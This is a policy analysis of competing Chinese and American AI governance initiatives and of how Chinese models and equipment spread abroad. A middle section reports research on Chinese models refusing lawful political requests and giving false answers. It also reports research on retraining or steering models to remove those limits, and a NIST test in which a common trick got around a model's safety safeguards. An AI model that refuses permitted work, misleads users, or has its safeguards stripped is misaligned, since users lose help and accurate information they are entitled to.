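China presents all this as a matter of fairness. A commentary in Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), argues that developing countries are badly under-represented in decisions about AI and that AI governance is already seriously fragmented. On this view, WAICO would reduce that fragmentation rather than add to it. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo performance by one country. In a position paper for a UN meeting that month, China added that all countries have the right to choose their own path in digital technology.

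The complaint about representation is justified. No foreign government had a say in the June 2026 cutoff of Anthropic's models. Guterres said much the same as Xi when he told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A seat in WAICO gives a country no say over American models, and nothing in the summaries indicates that it gives any say over Chinese models either.

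Basu is much more critical of the same diplomacy. He argues that China treats AI governance as a way to strengthen state control and wants the rest of the world to reflect the Communist Party's domestic norms. For years China spread its influence mainly by exporting equipment. Now it also tries to change the principles that governments profess. Basu calls these "two sides of the same coin", because the exports increase China's power and the diplomacy makes its approach look legitimate. He expects Beijing to use WAICO to settle positions among friendly countries before taking them to the UN.

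He adds that the Trump administration has made this easier. It has cut the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy and left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet. When American officials discuss AI with foreign governments, they mostly talk about buying American technology. A developing country that wants help writing an AI law may therefore find that China offers much more of it than the United States.

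Basu's main evidence is the history of the internet. Few countries copied China's system for censoring foreign websites at first, but internet shutdowns and content blocking have since spread to many countries, including democracies such as India and Indonesia. Basu says this mostly reflects domestic politics and that these countries did not simply copy China, which makes the example a little weaker as evidence of Chinese influence. It does show that China can benefit from a norm without persuading anyone to adopt it, since many governments already want more control over what their citizens read.

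For AI, he gives the hypothetical example of a Chinese language model that censors material about the right to protest wherever people use it. This censorship would not require WAICO, because it would come with the model.

The two accounts can be reconciled because sovereignty, in the Chinese documents, protects governments from other governments. It would protect a ministry from foreign pressure whether the ministry wanted strong privacy laws or wanted to read its citizens' chatbot conversations. The Chinese offer can therefore be fair to states, as Beijing says, and still give people no protection from their own governments, which is Basu's worry. European officials also talk about digital sovereignty, but TNW notes that they mean control over their own infrastructure and data more than freedom from foreign interference.

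The principle that each government should choose its own path is a problem for frontier safety because harm from a dangerous model can cross borders, yet other governments would have no right to ask how the developer tested it. China's proposals for threat sharing and mutual recognition are in tension with this principle, and Beijing has not explained which would take priority if a government refused to share what it knew.

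### What the later signatures show

Basu published his essay on 21 May 2026, eight weeks before the signing ceremony. He wrote that developing countries used some Chinese products and went to Chinese seminars, but had not explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy or backed the institutions it proposed. He expected them to keep dealing with China, the United States and Europe as it suited them, and thought many also saw value in human rights safeguards.

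The part about institutions is now out of date. Most of WAICO's 38 signatories are developing countries, including large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as well as diplomatically isolated governments. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, endorsed WAICO, saying it could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI.

His broader point, that they have not adopted China's vision wholesale, has held up better. Members gave up very little by signing, since China had promised that membership would bring no unnecessary constraints and would not interfere with other partnerships. Several are clearly acting on that promise. Brunei signed in July and is still planning a large data center with American vendors. Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO and still need American chips. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing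 countries" in the AI race, carefully describing the appeal without quite accepting it.

The signatories also disagree about a lot. Brazil and Iran, for example, are unlikely to agree on any censorship law. The signatories share an interest in cheap technology, training and a larger say, and they can pursue all of these while ignoring the rest of the Chinese program.

How WAICO's members act at the UN will be better evidence about Basu's prediction than their signatures. The prediction would be more credible if they began bringing an agreed position to the General Assembly, particularly on a question where they had disagreed before, such as whether outsiders may inspect a country's AI models. They hold 38 of the Assembly's 193 votes, about a fifth, so they would need support from many other countries.

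## Chinese models and equipment in use abroad

A ministry can use Chinese AI without its government joining WAICO or endorsing any of Beijing's plans. When it buys a camera system or downloads a model, it also gets any rules the developer has built into the product. Surveillance equipment provides the longest record of what happens after adoption, because Chinese companies were selling it abroad well before they had language models.

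### Who bought surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, counted international sales of AI suited to surveillance, mainly facial recognition. They started from the sources of a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, then searched for other deals by the companies it named and by 2,878 surveillance companies in a financial database. Software flagged likely deals and a person checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries.

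China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The two countries differed more in their customers. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies averaged 2.4 purchases from the United States and 1.6 from China, while autocracies and weak democracies averaged 0.8 from the United States and 2.2 from China.

Part of that gap could arise because mature democracies tend to be richer, so Beraja and colleagues controlled for the size of the buyer's economy and its distance from the seller. They also used China's exports of other advanced technology as a benchmark. On this comparison, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a country if it was an autocracy or weak democracy. The American figure was about zero. Chinese aid did not explain the difference.

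When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, a large increase, the country's chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, though the margins of error are wide. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, which suggests that the unrest caused them. There was no similar pattern in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

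The effect of the cameras once installed is much harder to establish. Election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest, but a government tightening its control may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. The researchers acknowledge that the purchases and the decline may both result from a move toward more political control. They found a similar though less certain decline where such governments had bought American systems. Their data come from public announcements, so secret sales are missing, and the contract value is known for only about 5 per cent of deals. American companies may not have announced sales to embarrassing customers, but the results were similar when the researchers compared China with the rest of the world excluding the United States.

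Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to measuring the equipment's effect. They examined 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. For each recipient, they used data from other countries to estimate what would have happened without Huawei. In autocracies, the projects led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, web filtering and punishment of people for what they posted. They found none of these effects in democracies, and attribute their absence to courts, legislatures, the press and civil society.

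Carter and Carter, who disagree with Beraja and colleagues about where the technology goes, found that Huawei's projects followed market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid, and that the type of government made no difference. Both findings could be right, because they cover different products. Almost any poor country wants a cheaper phone network, whereas facial recognition appeals more to governments worried about protests.

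Chinese equipment makes repression easier, but neither study shows China requiring a buyer to repress anyone. The buyer's own institutions determine how the equipment is used. Huawei's networks, for example, generally include devices that can inspect and block internet traffic. Carter and Carter cite research that found these devices in 72 countries and found them used for censorship in at least 18.

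### How many people use the open models

Language models have spread faster than cameras, partly because many of them are free. Chinese models now have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to CFR, an American think tank. Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has also started releasing their weights, according to Stanford HAI.

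Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same file every night and a company may serve a million customers with a model it downloaded once. National totals also don't show the large differences between models. CAISI found that one month after its release in November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10 per cent as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5 per cent as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, although CAISI considered Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time.

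These figures exclude people who use a model through the developer's website or app. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Other people use a Chinese model inside a product with a different name, and they may also be missing from counts of Chinese AI users. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on one of Moonshot's Kimi models.

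After a model is downloaded, its licence is the only rule the developer can still enforce in court, and most users will hardly notice it. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's licence is stricter, requiring large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that Meta's licence for its Llama models also has a restrictive commercial clause. Moonshot's clause protects the company's income and applies to businesses that are fairly easy to find and sue.

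Companies also give models away partly to make money. Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to its cloud service, and Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it released K3. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives several other reasons, including geopolitical prestige and a wish to undermine American labs' revenue.

### Political limits inside the models

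In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the English-language requests when they concerned China, 24 per cent when they concerned a foreign democracy, and 28 per cent when the place was fictional. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user toward official channels.

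The models also refused requests to organize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Researchers have found the same priority in China's censorship of social media, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses posts that could bring crowds together. The models were less selective, refusing 42 per cent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone.

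For foreign users, the results only partly support Basu's worry that censorship travels with a model. A Ghanaian who wants help with a petition in Accra would probably get it, but the 24 per cent refusal rate for requests set outside China is still high, since the American models refused none of them. The American models also treated China differently, refusing 23 per cent of the requests set there.

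These tests could not show whether the refusals came from the weights or from filters in the developer's hosted service, which matters because a download includes only the weights. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) shows how a filter in the service can work. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports through Moonshot's own access point but answered all 20 through another company's. Some of the reports quoted Xi or mentioned protests in Hong Kong. Six of the questions were about Nintendo and were apparently refused by mistake.

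Other restrictions are in the weights. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) directly tested two open-weight Qwen3 models with 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which means they had learned the facts and were later trained to suppress them. Running a Chinese model on American hardware keeps the user's data out of China, as Just Security notes, but it doesn't undo the model's training.

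False answers are a bigger problem than refusals because they are harder for users to notice. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes a Chinese model that identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A student who had never heard of Liu might believe this answer.

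How often users encounter this behaviour depends on the language they use. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and agreement was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. Liu and colleagues tested requests for help instead and found a different pattern. The gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other places was smaller in Chinese than in English, while the extra resistance to requests for help organizing people was almost the same in both. Counting refusals can mislead, though, because the models evaded 23 per cent of political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English.

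Choosing an American model does not entirely avoid the Chinese government's influence. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. These models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Developers everywhere train on text from the internet, and the Chinese government controls much of what people publish there in Chinese, so its views can enter American models without any Chinese company's involvement.

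### What a user can remove

Anyone who has the weights can change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes one group that retrained DeepSeek R1 on factual answers to the questions it had avoided, and another that found and removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship. Both groups reported fewer political refusals and little loss of ability. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reduced political refusals in a large Qwen model by adjusting its internal signals while it ran.

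The training examples do not have to mention China. When Casademunt and colleagues trained the Qwen models on general examples of honest answers, the models answered more truthfully about the forbidden subjects. Showing a model a few truthful answers to other questions before asking about those subjects also helped. But none of their methods removed every false answer, so a newspaper that adapted Qwen this way would still need to check what it said about Xinjiang.

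Researchers disagree about whether the restrictions pass to a new model trained on a Chinese model's answers, a process called distillation. *R1dacted* (2025), which used more than 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek R1 censored, found that they did, though imperfectly. The American company CTGT found in July 2026 that the restrictions did not pass from DeepSeek V4 Flash to a model it had trained for financial work. The DeepSeek model's answer to a question about detention camps for Uyghurs stated that there was no evidence of them, while the answer from CTGT's model stated that there was. Albergotti points out that CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. The results may differ because the models differed or because the companies chose different training examples.

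Most users will probably never do any of this. A school that installs Qwen to answer questions about algebra has little reason to pay an engineer to correct its account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. The model's political defaults will remain there even though nobody in Beijing is enforcing them.

Retraining can also remove safeguards that most people would want to keep. Albergotti warns that if censorship is easy to remove, so are limits on helping hackers. Some Chinese models had weak limits to begin with. NIST reports that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

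### Chinese rules that stay in China

Within China, the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before opening to the public. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to the research institute CEIAS. Since September 2025, a separate rule has required online services to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

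These duties fall on services, and Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits the regulation to services for the public in mainland China. Pan and Xu describe the Measures more broadly, as requiring government approval for every Chinese language model before release. A clinic in Lagos that runs Qwen on its own computer doesn't have to register with the Chinese authorities, pass a Chinese assessment or put the labels China requires on its letters. Any duty to label them would come from Nigerian law.

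The rules can still influence what the clinic downloads. A developer offering a model in China must make it acceptable to regulators there, and training one model for all markets is cheaper than training two. Pan and Xu asked models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, ChatGLM, which came out before the Interim Measures took effect, refused 10 per cent of the questions, while three other Chinese models refused between 32 and 60 per cent. This is consistent with the rules having increased censorship, but one early model is not much evidence, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown causation.

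Regulators can keep adjusting the limits on AI services inside China. During a campaign in 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had companies improve their filters for political and pornographic material, and it can fine or close a company that does not comply. It has no such power over a clinic abroad that runs a downloaded model. If Beijing banned a new subject next year, Chinese services would have to block it, but copies already downloaded abroad would keep answering as before.

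### Why equipment gives a supplier more control

Hosted models and hardware leave the supplier with more to do after the sale, and so with more ways to apply pressure.

| What the buyer uses | Rules that come with it | What the supplier can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Behaviour learned in training, and a licence | Sue over the licence or withhold the next version |
| A hosted Chinese model | The same behaviour, plus filters in the service | Change the filters or close the account |
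| Huawei AI hardware | Huawei's technical formats and software | Delay parts, updates, repairs or expansion |

The supplier of a hosted model can change its rules for every customer at once. Huawei launched an Arabic language model when it opened a cloud region in Egypt. That model could stop answering certain questions without warning, and an Egyptian company that uses it through Huawei's cloud would have no older copy to go back to.

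A hardware supplier gains control more slowly but keeps it longer, because a data center continues to need parts and updates. Huawei leads China's AI chip industry, though in 2025 MERICS, a German think tank, judged that Chinese chips did not yet match Nvidia's. The Jamestown Foundation cites an estimate that it takes four Huawei chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip. A buyer therefore needs more equipment, and probably more of Huawei's engineers, for the same result. Programs written for Nvidia's software also need adapting to run on Huawei's chips, so a buyer that switches to Huawei has to pay again to switch back.

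Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE gained this sort of position in telecommunications. In 2006, ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state-backed credit to build a national network, without asking it to liberalize its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia was left with so little bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some, as Sharma recounts.

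Rich countries have also had trouble giving up Chinese equipment. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove it from rural American networks. Approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work is still unfinished. American officials had feared that China would use the equipment to spy or to shut down networks in a war. Sharma notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of state spying through a Huawei backdoor, and in her view China's power came from dependence on the equipment.

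A shortage of chips limits how far Huawei can repeat this with AI. The Jamestown Foundation describes production capacity as a continuing constraint, and every chip Huawei sells abroad is one that a Chinese developer can't use. For now, Huawei's influence in most countries probably depends more on its networks and cloud services than on its AI chips.

### Testing the Huawei comparison

Emily Weinstein, the former Commerce official, told Axios in June 2026 that China's open models were another example of "the Huawei strategy". She said that if developing countries adopted them widely, the result could be a "Huawei model on steroids", with countries relying on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems.

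China has used state credit to sell network equipment cheaply. Huawei has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, and engineers tend to prefer systems they already know. American companies run similar courses, so this training is partly a normal way for technology companies to find customers.

The comparison is much weaker for the models themselves. A phone company replacing Huawei's equipment has to change the radios on its towers, while a ministry replacing Qwen can install another model, test it and adapt its own programs. Chinese models also run on American chips. Sharma says adapting a Chinese model takes days, not years, and many African projects that describe themselves as sovereign depend heavily on American clouds. The leading regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately mix American and Chinese components. Weinstein's warning about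 incompatible infrastructure therefore describes a possibility, not how most countries use Chinese models today.

Chinese companies are trying to tie their models to Chinese chips. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model that used an unusual data format, which it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its next major model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware on the first day. These efforts could produce packages like the one Malaysia briefly planned, which would have run DeepSeek on Huawei chips. Sharma concludes that the comparison fails for the weights but holds for the chips, clouds, financing and training around them. That seems right, but the chips would have to become good and plentiful enough to sell widely.

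The Washington Examiner's *The TikTok playbook is now China's AI strategy* compares the Chinese labs to TikTok instead. This comparison better fits how the models spread, since developers often choose them because they are good and cheap, without any contract between governments. But DeepSeek can't change a model that someone has already downloaded, whereas TikTok's owner can change what every user sees at any time. In this respect, open weights give China less control than either Huawei or TikTok did.

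China's remaining control over these users comes mostly from its ability to withhold future models. This would hurt countries that depend on regular improvements from Chinese labs, and Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. The threat would work best against a user whose tools and staff were tied to one Chinese model family. It would have little effect on a ministry that was satisfied with its current model or could switch to an American or European one. Carrying it out would also undermine the main attraction of Chinese models, which is that nobody can take them away.

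Washington may be better able than Beijing to interrupt some of these deployments. The Trump administration has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and putting Moonshot on the Entity List. More than 230 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, have warned against broad restrictions on open models. If American cloud companies had to stop hosting Kimi, a ministry in Accra that ran it on one of their servers would lose the service but could load the same weights onto its own machine.

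## Pax Silica and the countries asked to choose

A ministry that runs a Chinese model on an American server depends on both governments tolerating the combination. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling partner countries that they could not belong to Pax Silica, the department's supply-chain grouping, while also belonging to competing AI initiatives. Kazakhstan had just joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Malaysia and Kenya have bought from both the US and China, with rather different results.

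### The declaration of December 2025

The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). Jacob Helberg of the State Department chaired the meeting. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as signatories that day, but the Netherlands did not formally join until June 2026.

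Most of the *Pax Silica Declaration* concerns supply. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", build trusted data centers and cable networks, and protect private investment from dumping and overcapacity. They also want to cooperate in enforcing their own policies for keeping sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They clearly have China in mind, though they do not name it.

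In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This is much weaker than a guarantee, because the American government could cut off a model for 18 days, as it did in June 2026, and still claim to have kept the commitment.

The rest of the declaration commits the signatories to just as little. They affirm, recognize, encourage and believe various things, but they set no deadline, budget or penalty, and they don't promise to stay out of other groupings. The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, as Tao (2026) reported in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

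On safety, the signatories call "trustworthy systems" essential to their security and prosperity but don't explain how to identify one. They list "frontier foundation models" among the areas where they would like to cooperate, alongside minerals refining and transport logistics. The declaration therefore presents the most capable models as products to develop and sell, and the signatories don't agree to any tests or limits for them.

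### Who belongs, and what they get

Ten more joined the group at a second summit on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Tanner and colleagues put the total at 24. Italy had joined by the start of August, according to Times.am's *ԱՄՆ-ը ողջունել է Իտալիայի միանալը Pax Silica նախաձեռնությանը* (2026), and *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, gives 25 signatories for that month. India, Finland, Sweden, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are also in the group.

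Bean gives a higher count in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, listing 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, but Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement and did not sign the declaration. Bean also reports complaints that the group is unfocused, centered on the United States, and oddly composed, since Canada and Mexico are missing. France, one of the loudest critics inside the EU, has described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

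The benefits of membership are still fairly limited. Members can take part in joint investment opportunities. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It later invited bids to build a system, starting in Panama's ports, that would verify cargo cryptographically and speed approved shipments through customs. This could become a useful security condition if it helped officials detect diverted chips. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million the government had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract, worth up to $50 million, by mid-November.

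In July 2026, participants in a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized asked much the same question. Several questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public roadmap. They also said that many signatories wanted reassurance about their access to American frontier models after the government's hold on Fable 5. If they are right, some governments joined partly to get assurances of access that the declaration does not give.

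### The AI Opportunity Statement

The June summit also produced the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. The United States and 34 other governments signed it. The statement has more signatories than Pax Silica has members, so a country can endorse the American approach to AI without joining the supply-chain group.

This is the closest Washington has come to asking a large group of countries for a common approach to AI law, in this case restraint in regulating. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation and aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". They want to ease cross-border investment, expand access to computing power and work on trusted models, both open and closed. They will also explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to other countries, which would make some of today's buyers partners in the American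 program.

The signatories' text does not include the word "safety". It mentions testing only as something companies and citizens should be free to do with their own AI systems when they deploy them. The signatories do not give outside laboratories a role or regulators a reason to delay a release.

None of this prevents a signatory from passing a strict safety law. The statement expresses shared intentions, and a government could argue that a good test encourages innovation by making customers less nervous. But the statement would probably be more useful to opponents of such a law. An American official who disliked a partner's draft law could point out that the partner had promised a pro-growth approach, and the partner would have no equally clear sentence about safety to cite.

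### Ten countries in San Francisco

On 15 November 2026, ten of the Pax Silica countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Pax Silica's seven original signatories, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common way to identify two kinds of assets that need protection.

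One is sensitive technology, which includes software, materials, components and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The State Department said the declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

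The path consists of five proposed working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. The last group could in principle take up frontier safety, because a model that can break into a power company's control system threatens the infrastructure that the signatories want to protect. But as Times of Oman describes it, the declaration treats AI as something to guard from thieves and hostile governments, and barely addresses the harm AI itself might do.

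| Text | Signatories | Main undertakings | Closest wording to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first; 25 by August 2026 | Reduce dependence on unreliable suppliers; cooperate on investment and on protecting technology | "Trustworthy systems", undefined |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 | Favor pro-innovation regulation; explore joint AI exports | "Secure and trusted" AI |
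| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Identify and protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure | A proposed working group on security and resilience |

None of the ten partners that had joined in June signed in San Francisco. Their absence may mean little, since the meeting was billed as a retreat for founders, but it suggests that an inner circle is forming. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the result "an exclusive small circle" and accused the signatories of politicizing the supply chain.

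Joining Pax Silica gave countries little protection from American export controls. Singapore signed on 15 November. Four days later, the new American rule on remote access took effect, and exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore.

### The draft letter

The draft letter that Reuters described in August 2026 would have turned these loose commitments into an exclusive relationship. According to Outlook Business, citing the Reuters report, the State Department addressed the draft to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, which include the United States itself.

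The department wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It urged governments to "choose deliberately" and described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment, more than "merely a membership subscription". Under the draft, a country could not stay in Pax Silica while belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft named neither China nor WAICO, but Arise News' *US Tells Allies To Choose Between Washington And Beijing* quotes an unnamed American official who doubted that a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while signing up for an initiative "designed by China" to advance a competing vision.

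The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The draft letter had no date, and TNW reported later in August that the department still had not sent it. On 9 September, Aida Haidar's (2026) Astana Times article *Experts* still cited Reuters' report that Washington had not decided whether or when to send it. No one has publicly confirmed since then that the letter was sent. It may have had some effect anyway, because every government it was meant for could read its most striking passages in the news.

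China's embassy in Washington replied that politicizing technology would "only stifle global AI advances". Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, a trade research group, accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" across the world market. Beijing can sound relaxed about this because only the American draft would force any country to leave a partnership. China has promised WAICO's members that joining will not interfere with their other partnerships.

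The draft's reasoning has some problems. Pax Silica deals mainly with supply chains, while WAICO's first priority is training and technical cooperation, so they only partly duplicate each other. It is also unclear which of WAICO's expectations conflict with American ones, because its members promise so little in the official summaries. A better argument is that a government with close Chinese ties might let protected technology leak. But then the State Department should care more about who maintains a partner's data centers than about whether the partner belongs to WAICO, and the published extracts don't mention data centers.

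The threatened penalty is also weak by itself. A country expelled from Pax Silica would lose some investment opportunities and a part in the group's discussions. El-Taher (2026), in *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations*, thinks a forced choice could also affect access to advanced chips, data centers and important markets. Restricting that access would require separate decisions, mostly by the Commerce Department, which had not tied chip licences to Pax Silica membership in any published rule. Much of the letter's leverage would come from governments still worrying about losing access.

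If countries did obey such a letter, none would belong to both groupings. This would not split frontier safety standards now, because neither grouping has any. But if both later adopted such standards, no shared member could press them to accept each other's tests.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It was the first Central Asian country in the American group, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), and in August it was the only country known to belong to both. Aida Haidar describes joining both as a continuation of Kazakhstan's decades-old policy of working with Russia, China, the United States and Europe without depending on any one of them.

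Kazakhstan's purchases are just as mixed. In July 2025 it opened a national supercomputer that uses Nvidia's H200 chips, and that November President Tokayev announced a further $2 billion agreement with Nvidia. The announcement doesn't guarantee a working data center, but it shows where Kazakhstan hopes to get its best processors. Meanwhile, the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua have supplied many of the surveillance cameras in its cities. The government could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips and use it to analyze pictures from Chinese cameras.

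Neither the United States nor China wrote Kazakhstan's AI law. Tokayev signed it in November 2025 and it took effect in January 2026, before Kazakhstan joined either country's grouping. The law draws most heavily on the EU's AI Act. It sorts systems by risk and bans or restricts uses such as social scoring, covert manipulation and some emotion recognition. It also requires labels on synthetic content, an idea that could have come from Europe or China, since both have such a rule. The law is a serious attempt at regulation, but it is not a frontier safety standard, because it grades systems by the harm they could do where they are used, and a very capable general model does not automatically land in the top grade.

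Pressure on Kazakhstan grew after the leak. In *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, Aliya Haidar (2026) describes Washington as hardening its position. *Pax Silica или WAICO*, a report by Azattyq Asia, Radio Free Europe's Central Asian service, said Kazakhstan was reportedly being asked to choose, though this may refer only to the leaked draft. By early September, Kazakhstan was still in both groups, and neither supplier had announced a penalty.

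The State Department has reasons to be patient with Kazakhstan. When the country joined Pax Silica, American officials pointed to its large reserves of critical minerals, which the group was set up partly to secure. Expelling it would leave the United States with fewer potential suppliers.

Washington can also apply pressure more quietly. Kazakhstan is not one of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026, but the United States has required a licence for advanced chips going there since 2023. If officials became unhappy about WAICO, they could take longer to process licence applications. Nobody outside the two governments could tell such a delay from ordinary bureaucracy, so the absence of a public penalty is only moderately reassuring.

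### Malaysia

Malaysia's involvement with a Chinese AI package lasted about a day. On 19 May 2025, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching announced a national AI project that would use Huawei's Ascend chips and a DeepSeek model. She said Malaysia would install 3,000 of the Huawei units by 2026. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promptly cited the project as proof that the full Chinese stack had arrived.

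The next day Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei. Malaysia's trade ministry said the project was a private company's initiative and not an agreement between governments, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Officials did not explain the reversal. A week earlier, on the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS had warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, even outside the United States. Malaysia was also hosting billions of dollars of data centers for American cloud companies. This looks like American leverage over Malaysia's choice of hardware, but it is hard to tell how much Malaysia gave up without knowing how firm the Huawei plan was.

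Two months later, Malaysia began requiring anyone re-exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips to get a permit and give the authorities 30 days' notice. American officials had wanted security conditions of this kind because they suspected that chips were reaching China through Malaysia.

On 26 October 2025, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and Trump signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which put several such expectations in writing. If the United States restricts imports from another country on security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for doing so. It must align with American export controls and make sure its companies do not "backfill or undermine" them. It must also consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If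 Malaysia signs a new free trade agreement with such a country and consultations fail, the United States may end the deal and bring back its higher tariffs.

These clauses go much further than anything in the Pax Silica texts. A Malaysian company that sold a Chinese customer something American firms were forbidden to sell could put its government in breach. The Malaysian government pointed out that the clause on matching restrictions applies only to shared security concerns, which leaves it some room to dispute whether a concern is shared. China's commerce ministry still expressed "grave concerns" the following month.

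The agreement was to take effect only after both governments completed their legal procedures, so the signature alone does not show that Malaysia has applied any of this. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court also ruled that the emergency powers behind Trump's reciprocal tariffs did not authorize them. The ruling somewhat weakened the American side of the bargain, because a country has less reason to carry out concessions it made to avoid a tariff if a court removes the tariff.

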